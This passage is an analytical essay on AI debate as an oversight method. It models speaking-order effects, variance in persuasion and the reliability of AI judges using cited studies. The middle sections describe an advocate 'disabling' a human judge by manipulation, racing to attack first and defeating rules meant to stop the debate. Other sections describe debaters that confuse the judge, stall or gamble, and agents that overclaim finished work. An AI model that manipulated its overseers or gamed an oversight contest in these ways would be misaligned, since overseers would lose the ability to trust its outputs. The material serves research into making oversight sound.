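Real judges don't update perfectly. Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, studied a judge who underreacts, so her new belief is a mixture of her old one and the one Bayes' rule gives. They found that a single speaker can often gain by releasing information to such a judge in stages, which never works on a fully rational judge.

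The same updating rule also favours whoever speaks last when two speakers compete. Suppose a panellist starts out 50% confident that A is right and always moves halfway to where the evidence should take her. A presents evidence that is nine times as likely if A is right, and then B presents equally strong evidence for the other side. A rational judge would go from 50% to 90% and back to 50%. The panellist goes from 50% to 70% and then to 45%. If each side's evidence were 99 times as likely instead of nine, she would end at 39%. B moves her further than A did because she starts further from where B's evidence should take her.

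*Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992), by Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn, presents a psychological model in which contrary evidence lowers a strong opinion more than a weak one. They also found that people who revise their opinion after each item of evidence tend to favour the latest one, while people who answer only at the end may favour the earliest, especially if the items are short and simple. Measuring order effects by asking the panel for its opinion after every speech might therefore lead it to favour the last speaker.

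Forgetting can favour either side, depending on when the judge has to decide. In *Recency and Primacy in Persuasion as a Function of the Timing of Speeches and Measurements* (1959), Norman Miller and Donald Campbell presented the two sides of a damages trial either back to back or a week apart. People gave their opinions either right after hearing the second side or a week later.

| | Opinion straight away | Opinion a week later |
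|---|---|---|
| Sides back to back | No clear order effect | First side favoured |
| Sides a week apart | Last side favoured | No clear order effect |

The closer does best when the opener's case has faded and its own is still fresh. If a speech lost half its persuasive effect in a week, the odds would be the same as in the two-speech example, even if neither advocate rebutted the other. A government that heard A one week and B the next, then voted immediately, would be using the timetable that was worst for the opener among Miller and Campbell's four.

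Political messages show a similar pattern. Chong and Druckman had found that strong opposing frames largely offset each other in a single sitting. Their later study, *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), separated competing frames by days or weeks. Most people then gave more weight to the latest frame because the effect of the earlier one had decayed, but people who had thought about the messages more deliberately held on to the opinion they had formed first. Whether opposing advocates cancel out may therefore depend on timing as well as on equal strength. A panel of careful thinkers might still show order effects, since they could give too much weight to their early conclusions.

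In *Order of Presentation at Trial* (1972), Laurens Walker, John Thibaut and Virginia Andreoli had people judge an assault case after hearing the same facts in different orders. The side that presented second had an advantage. Miller and Campbell had found no clear order effect when people heard both sides together and decided at once, but given the 1972 result, a short timetable doesn't guarantee that order won't matter.

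### A message that disables the judge

In all of these examples, the panellist can still listen to the second speaker, but a sufficiently powerful first speaker might prevent that. Wei Dai raised this problem in 2019 in the comments on Michael Cohen's *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, which proposes keeping a powerful AI system sealed in a room with a human operator. Cohen had suggested adding a second copy of the system with the opposite reward, as in debate.

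Wei Dai pointed out that an advocate about to lose could accuse its opponent of trying to take over the judge's mind, and warn the judge not to read any further. The judge couldn't ask the opponent for its side without risking a takeover. She couldn't safely rely on the accuser either, because the accusation might itself be the attack.

Cohen replied that debate rests on the idea that it is harder to mystify a judge than to expose someone else's mystification. If so, an honest opponent can explain what the attacker is doing, and the attacker will lose. Wei Dai objected that this assumes away a whole class of weaknesses, such as "the equivalent of a buffer overflow bug in a network stack". A buffer overflow is a programming fault that lets an overlong message overwrite parts of a computer's memory that it should not reach, so an attacker can take control of the machine just by sending it a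 message. A later message explaining the attack would not help, because the attacker would already have control.

Nobody has shown that people have a weakness like this, and the persuasive effects measured in conversations with AI systems are far weaker. Wei Dai himself worried less about hypnosis than about an AI talking someone into a world view that served its purposes. A might convince a panellist that anyone who doubts machine suffering is repeating the excuses of slave owners, so that every argument B makes counts against B. If this halved the effect of B's later speech, and B rebutted nothing, A would win 69% of the time with a push of 1, the same advantage the closer had in the two-speech example.

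Equal skill would not prevent a disabling attack. In *The "AI Debate" Debate*, a 2020 discussion on the Alignment Forum, a commenter compares the debaters to two equally good basketball players who shoot at the same hoop from opposite sides, each trying to score first. The commenter hopes the balls will keep colliding above the rim, but thinks it more likely that one player will score.

The opener has an advantage when the advocates race to disable the judge. Suppose they alternate messages until one succeeds, each message has a probability h of succeeding, and no later message can undo a success. The opener then wins with probability 1/(2 − h), which is 53% when h is 10%, 67% when h is 50%, and 91% when h is 90%. Greater power on both sides therefore helps the opener when attacks are unanswerable, although it helped the closer when arguments could be answered.

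An attacker might not need to go first. In a discussion of Irving and colleagues' paper, one commenter asked why an advocate with such an attack couldn't also win when playing second. An honest opponent would have to notice the weakness, recognise the attempt to exploit it, and convince the judge before the attack took effect. The commenter saw no reason to think this would be possible for every human weakness. A co-author of the paper replied that they were not convinced debate would defend against this kind of attack, and thought that restricting the debaters to short sentences would help but wouldn't fix the problem.

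### Why rules for stopping the debate fail

Cohen proposed letting an advocate stop the judge from reading anything more from its opponent. A random draw would then give that advocate a 25% chance of winning, so it would have little reason to raise a false alarm unless it was already losing badly.

Wei Dai replied that this would make attacking the judge a mostly winning strategy. B would win outright if the attack worked and would still win 75% of the time if A caught it. The debate might turn into a race to attack first. Changing those odds would only shift the problem, not solve it.

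| A's chance of winning after it stops the debate | When a false alarm helps A | B's chance of winning if A catches an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | When A's chance is below 25% | 75% |
| 50% | When A's chance is below 50% | 50% |
| 75% | When A's chance is below 75% | 25% |

Suppose A would win an honest debate with probability q, and wins with probability p if it stops the debate. In general, no value of p deters both A from raising false alarms and B from attacking. To deter false alarms, p must be no higher than q. To deter attacks, p must be at least q, because otherwise B would do better by getting caught than by debating honestly. Only p = q meets both conditions, and the organisers couldn't set it without knowing how the honest debate would go. Even then, B would gain by attacking if A sometimes failed to catch it in time. Deterring B would then require p to be higher than q, which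 would give A a reason to raise false alarms.

But the judge can't tell a real alarm from a false one. Cohen later suggested making A explain what B was doing instead of simply asking for silence. This would work against flattery or a misleading statistic, which a panellist can recognise once someone points it out. But to assess A's explanation of an attack equivalent to a buffer overflow, she would have to keep reading B, which is what the attacker needs.

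The organisers could instead void the debate and start again with a new panel, but a losing advocate would then have a reason to provoke an alarm to get a second chance. They could also appoint an observer. In the same discussion, Cohen described a divided room where a second operator watches the first for signs of hypnosis and can only end the session. That would limit what the attacker gains from controlling the first operator. In a contest, though, ending the session might help the losing advocate, which could try to make a panellist merely look hypnotised. An observer who reads the messages would also be exposed to the attack.

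### Evidence from AI debates

Experiments with AI debaters have found order effects in both directions. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) used 145 questions without agreed answers, most of them moral dilemmas. GPT-o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated one another, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged. Each debater gave three speeches of about 200 words. In the sequential version, the second debater could see the first debater's latest speech before replying.

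The second debater won significantly more than half of the 290 debates in five of the six pairings. The exception was GPT-o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest debater against the weakest, where the difference in skill may have hidden the effect of order. These results are the most direct evidence of a last-word advantage in AI debates on moral questions.

The second debater's success isn't a clean measure of the advantage of speaking second, because of how the debaters got their sides. In each sequential debate, one model chose its side after reading a description of a judge designed to disagree with the model's own view. Models often switched sides to please this judge, although the real judge had no such personality. Models were less persuasive when they argued against their own views. If the model that chose its side usually spoke first, some of the second debater's success came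 from its opponent's choice to argue against its own view.

Liu and colleagues found the opposite order effect in people. Readers of their detective debates named the right culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing him spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Overall, they picked whichever side spoke first about 61% of the time. The advantage of speaking first was about as large as the advantage of using a manipulative style. The side using such a style won 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second, which suggests that the disadvantage of speaking second offset the benefit of the style.

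However, these percentages come from only four stories, and the order never changed within a story. The side accusing the real culprit always spoke first in two stories and always spoke second in the other two. The stories where it spoke first may have been easier. Even if order had no effect, the two easiest stories would both land in that group by chance one time in six. To rule this out, the researchers would need to run each story in both orders, since recruiting thousands more readers for the same debates wouldn't help.

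If the difference between the two studies is real, their formats may help explain it. Liu and colleagues' readers knew nothing about the case until the opener described the scene, so they could have used the opener's account to interpret everything that followed. The ban on new evidence in the rebuttals also removed part of the closer's usual advantage. Carro and colleagues' judge received a short dilemma that needed less introduction. One study also used human judges and the other an AI model, and nobody has tested both on the same debates.

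### Speaking at the same time and swapping the order

Advocates can avoid the problem by submitting their speeches simultaneously. Each then sees only what its opponent said in earlier rounds, so both have the same number of chances to reply. In Li and Norman's model, simultaneous moves reveal at least as much as taking turns if the question has two possible answers, advisers don't randomise, and they can coordinate their tests freely. The adviser who would speak last prefers to take turns.

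Even when the advocates speak simultaneously, neither can answer the other's last speech. If B invents a withdrawn experiment in that speech, A has the same opportunity to invent something. The two lies might cancel out, though the panel would be better informed if it heard neither. The panellists also have to read one speech before the other. Carro and colleagues therefore showed the judge each simultaneous debate twice, with the speeches in opposite orders.

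Swapping the order this way makes a contest fair, but it doesn't always correct the errors that speaking order causes. Suppose the reasons favour A by 1, the panellist has no bias, and speaking last gives an advantage equal to the amount in the first column.

| Advantage of speaking last | A wins when it opens | A wins when it closes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 93% | 81% |
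| 2.5 | 7% | Over 99.9% | 53% |

Averaging the verdicts from both speaking orders almost removes a small order effect. If the effect is large, each verdict mostly reflects who spoke last, and the average is close to a coin toss. Swapping the order is most useful for testing whether the verdict depends on it. The organisers could have eight of the fifteen citizens hear A first and the other seven, in a separate room, hear B first. If the two rooms reached opposite verdicts, the government would have a good reason not to act on either, though with so few people a small difference could easily be chance.

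If judges in the different rooms agreed, that would show only that speaking order hadn't decided the vote, since a shared prejudice could also lead them to agree. In Carro and colleagues' simultaneous debates, the judge chose the same side of a dilemma 84.5% of the time on average, across 24 judgements that varied the debaters and the order of the speeches. The researchers think the judge's prior beliefs played a large part in this consistency. Some of the dilemmas were fairly clear-cut, so better reasons on one side could also explain it.

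## Chance and small differences in skill

Two audiences could hear the same advocates in the same order and still vote differently, because no advocate performs equally well every time. In the additive model so far, each push has had a fixed size. If the pushes vary, two advocates who are equal on average may perform very differently on the day of the vote.

### When equal advocates have unequal days

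Suppose both advocates' pushes have the same average but vary from contest to contest with standard deviation s. A might choose an image that the panellist remembers in one contest and an image that doesn't affect her in another. The averages still cancel, but the variation cancels only if the two pushes rise and fall together. The correlation ρ (rho) measures how closely they do. It is 0 if they vary independently and 1 if they always rise and fall by the same amount.

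Each advocate contributes a variance of s² to the difference between the pushes, and the part they share removes 2ρs², which leaves 2s²(1 − ρ). The panellist's own noise adds 1. The probability that she votes for A is then

P(A) = Φ((r + b) / √(1 + 2s²(1 − ρ))).

| How the pushes vary | A's chance when reasons outweigh bias (r + b = 1) | A's chance when bias outweighs reasons (r + b = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
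| Not at all | 84% | 31% |
| s = 5, ρ = 0.98 | 76% | 36% |
| s = 5, ρ = 0 | 56% | 47% |

With independent pushes of this size, the better case wins only slightly more than half the time, and even a correlation of 0.98 between the pushes lowers its chance of winning by 8 percentage points. Some variation is shared, as when a panellist in a suggestible mood responds more strongly to both advocates. Other variation affects only one side, as when A thinks of a brilliant metaphor and B doesn't.

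Such variation hardly matters at today's levels of persuasion. If a push of 0.2, about what Liu and colleagues measured for a manipulative style, varied by as much as its own size, the 84% would fall to 83%. The variation matters more as advocates become more persuasive. If an advocate's performance varies by a tenth of its average push, s is 0.5 when that average is 5 and 5 when it is 50.

The last column of the table shows that chance weakens the effect of bias as well as the effect of reasons. A panellist who would have voted against the better case 69% of the time does so 53% of the time when chance plays a larger part. So the more chance decides a contest, the less bias can. New debates before similar panels would show which matters more, because a strong shared bias would keep producing the same verdict, while chance would split the verdicts about evenly.

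### A one per cent edge

The advocates are also unlikely to be exactly equal in skill. In a more general version of the ratio formula for contests, the odds of winning are the ratio of the advocates' skills raised to a power k. The higher k is, the more a small difference in skill affects the odds. In a sprint, k is high, because a runner who is 1% faster finishes a metre ahead over 100 metres and nearly always wins.

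| k | Chance that an advocate with 1% more skill wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% |
| 10 | 52.5% |
| 100 | 73.0% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

Nobody has measured k for superhuman advocates. If it were 100, a 1% edge in skill could make the side with the better case more likely to lose. For example, if the merits favoured A by 2 to 1 and the panel were unbiased, a 1% edge for A's opponent would cut A's chance of winning from 67% to 43%.

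Chess players express differences in skill as Elo ratings, where every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A 73% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 173 points, and a 55% win rate to about 35. An advocate that has won 500 of 1,000 contests against its rival could, allowing for sampling error, have a true win rate from 47% to 53%. Narrowing that range to one percentage point either way would take nearly 10,000 contests.

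Even if two advocates' overall ratings are accurate, the two could be unevenly matched on a particular question. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* rates its debaters against one another, and also rates each model separately for arguing with and against its own initial view. The organisers of the citizen panel would need separate ratings like these on the topic of digital minds, since one system may argue against its own view while the other argues for its own.

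Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used the Elo formula differently, to rate judges against debaters. One model argued both sides of a question over three rounds, and another model judged, winning if it picked the right answer. The models' general ability, measured by users' votes on a public website, spanned 274 points. More capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge, while more capable judges did better on three of the four sets of questions. Cancellation predicts the debaters' flat results, because a stronger model strengthens both sides. With only twenty questions in each set, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest change.

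Engels and colleagues extended their fitted trends to estimate how often a trusted judge would successfully oversee debaters 400 points above it. Even with the best number of intermediate models, the estimate was 51.7%, barely better than guessing. That estimate goes beyond the range of ability they tested. A rate near 50% also wouldn't show that chance had decided the debates, because a judge who always chose the more confident speaker would be right half the time if confidence were unrelated to truth.

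Day-to-day variation in the advocates' pushes partly offsets a difference in their averages. Suppose A's push averages 50, B's averages 49, and reasons and bias are balanced. If neither push varies, A's 2% edge is enough to win 84% of the time. If both vary independently with s = 5, A wins 56% of the time. A tiny mismatch is therefore decisive when the advocates are steady, but the result is largely luck when they are erratic. For reasons to decide, the gap between the pushes must be small compared with the reasons, not just compared with the pushes. Keeping the gap that small gets harder as the advocates become more powerful.

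### Why the expected loser gambles

Irving and colleagues expected a losing debater to start a messy fight, as a losing Go player does, and the model shows how much this can help. With r + b = 1 and steady pushes, B wins 16% of the time. If B abandons its careful case and relies entirely on one startling comparison, which delights some panels and offends others, its push varies with s = 5 and is lower by 1 on average. B is then a worse advocate on average, but its chance of winning rises to 35%. Kovařík and Carey found that debaters may have an incentive to confuse the judge or stall, which can serve the same purpose.

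The gambler may also have the better case. If the panel's bias against A outweighs A's better reasons, so that r + b is −0.5, A has a 31% chance of winning. A gamble that doesn't weaken its case on average would raise that chance to 46%. A rule against wild arguments would then make the panel's bias more likely to decide the result.

An advocate can gamble on purpose only if it knows that it is behind, and AI debaters have been bad at judging this. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates on policy motions among ten models, each of which privately estimated its chance of winning after every speech. The average estimate rose from 73% after the opening speeches to 83% at the end, although the two sides' chances can't average more than 50%. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished at least 75% confident of winning. When models debated copies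 of themselves and were told that their chance was exactly 50%, their estimates still rose from 50% to 57%. Asking debaters to consider why their opponent might win cut the usual rise from about 10 points to 3.

Overconfident debaters will seldom gamble out of desperation, because they seldom realize they are losing. But training could teach them to gamble anyway, because it reinforces whatever wins more often from a losing position.

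### More judges or more debates

Adding panellists averages out their individual random errors but not a bias they share. If that bias leaves each panellist with a 31% chance of voting for A, who has the better case, expanding the panel from 15 to 101 cuts A's chance of a majority from 6% to about 3 in 100,000.

A larger panel doesn't remove luck in the speeches either, because every panellist hears the same ones. With r + b = 1 and independent pushes that vary with s = 5, A wins 56% of the time before one panellist and would still win only 56% of the time before an audience of millions.

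Only new debates can average out that luck. In the table, each debate has its own speeches and judge, and the side that wins most of the debates wins overall.

| Number of separate debates | A wins overall when r + b = 1 | A wins overall when r + b = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 47% |
| 15 | 67% | 41% |
| 101 | 87% | 29% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.9% | 4% |

The government could therefore raise the better case's chance of winning from 56% to 67%, without adding panellists, by having each of the fifteen hear a separate debate. This assumes that the reasons outweigh the bias. The gain would be smaller if the advocates reused the same speeches, because the same luck would then affect every debate.

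If the bias outweighs the reasons, repeating the debate makes the better case more likely to lose. The better case has a 47% chance of winning one erratic debate, but it is almost certain to lose when the results of a thousand are averaged. Averaging shows which side the reasons and bias together favor, but not how much each contributed.

### How often verdicts repeat

As of late 2026, no study seems to have rerun whole debates between matched advocates many times and counted how often the winner changed. Several studies have repeated only part of the process.

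Prasad and Nguyen gave each of their 60 policy debates to a jury of six AI judges, two copies each of three models. The jury was unanimous in 38.3% of the debates. One juror dissented in 18.3%, two dissented in 31.7%, and the jury split three against three in 11.7%. By these figures, two jurors picked at random agreed 70% of the time. Part of that agreement came from a shared tendency to favour the side opposing the motion, which won 71.7% of the debates even though the researchers had written the motions to be balanced. Two jurors voting at random, each with a 71.7% chance of choosing the opposition, would have agreed 59% of the time.

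The jury therefore showed signs of both bias and instability. Opposing a motion may have been easier, since the other side had to defend a specific change, but there were no expert human verdicts to check this against. Prasad and Nguyen also report that identical debates sometimes received different verdicts, and they considered the jury too unreliable to use for their main findings.

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, measured how much a judge's verdicts vary when its inputs stay the same. GPT-4.1 compared two answers to each of about 500 coding and mathematics prompts, then repeated the same comparisons. It ran at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness from a model's output. The overall score moved by about one point, but the result for 21.2% of the prompts changed between a win, a tie and a loss. Of the 105 changes between the first two runs, 56 favoured one model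 and 49 the other, so they almost cancelled in the average. This cancellation helps someone ranking two models over hundreds of questions, but a government that needs one verdict can't rely on it.

Results changed more often in close cases, as the additive model predicts. When the judge had rated the two answers as equal, 43.4% of results changed on a rerun, compared with about 5% when it had a clear preference. A contest between two superb advocates on a disputed moral question may well be close, so it would be among the cases where noise matters most.

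Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two smaller OpenAI models compare each pair of good answers fifty times. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its own majority on the same pair. A majority vote needed 11 repeats to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all fifty, which could itself be wrong. The order of the answers varied at random between repeats, so order effects explain some of the changes in verdict.

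Rerunning the speeches as well as the judgement is closer to what the panel would need. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) studies free-form conversations between an AI assistant and a model playing the user, and another model gives the verdict. The researchers repeated 148 conversations from the same starting point, and separately held 300 conversations with each of eight models as the user.

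| What differed between the two verdicts | Study | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same judge, same two answers) | Yorke | 79% |
| The judge model | Yorke | 62–65% |
| The juror, for the same policy debate | Prasad and Nguyen | 70% |
| A human judge or an AI judge, for debates on COVID-19 claims | *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 66–68% |
| A new conversation with the same model as user | *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* | 79% |
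| A new conversation with a different model as user | *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* | About 73% |

Two coin tosses agree half the time, so these verdicts are far from random. The last two rows are the most relevant to matched advocates. Repeating the conversation with the same model playing the user lowered agreement, and replacing that model lowered it by only about 6 points more. Most of the disagreement therefore came from how a particular conversation happened to go. But these conversations had no opposing advocate, who might either reduce the effect of chance or add to it.

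### Judges that are consistent but biased

Some newer judges are much more consistent. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged each of 774 cases eight times, deciding whether an AI agent had admitted leaving a task unfinished. All eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. That question is clearer than most debates, but most models were also consistent in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), which had eight models judge attempts at persuasion in three separate runs. Seven agreed with themselves at least 86% of the time, and the eighth, MiniMax-M2.5, did so about 71% of the time.

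A judge can be consistent and still be biased. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) points out that a judge who always chose the first answer would score perfectly on a repeat test while being as biased as possible. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes a less extreme case, in which an AI judge assessing 2,160 attempts at customer-service tasks agreed with itself 98.2% of the time but with the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2% of the time. The judge's random variation is too small to explain that gap, so the two methods must differ systematically in what they count as success.

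As AI judges become more consistent, outcomes will depend less on noise in their judgments and more on reasons, stable biases and luck in the speeches. Using several judges helps only to the extent that their errors differ. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) asked four AI judges to find the step at which an agent had gone wrong. The two GPT-6 judges usually repeated their own answers, whereas GPT-5.5 and o3 usually didn't. The judges also fell into two groups, one that tended to place the error early and one that tended to place it late, so a panel's vote would depend partly on how many judges came from each group.

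A formula from survey statistics estimates that n judges whose errors have an average correlation of c provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)c) independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were individually right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as 1.4 judges.

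Making a panel of judges more independent doesn't always make it more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, and its majority was right 91.5% of the time. But the three leading models from different companies reached 93.3% on the same questions.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors were correlated, so the nine models were worth only 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with an expected number below one if their errors had been independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, no better in practice than its best member, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. At that level of correlation,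 even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

People may do better. On the same measure, Kohli reports values between 4.0 and 5.8 for human annotators across three sets of questions, which suggests their mistakes were more varied. The citizen panel would still gain little from size alone. If its members' errors had a correlation of 0.2, fifteen citizens would be equivalent to about four independent ones, and a thousand to about five. The government would probably learn more by holding a second debate before people with different experience of machines than by adding hundreds of citizens to the first.
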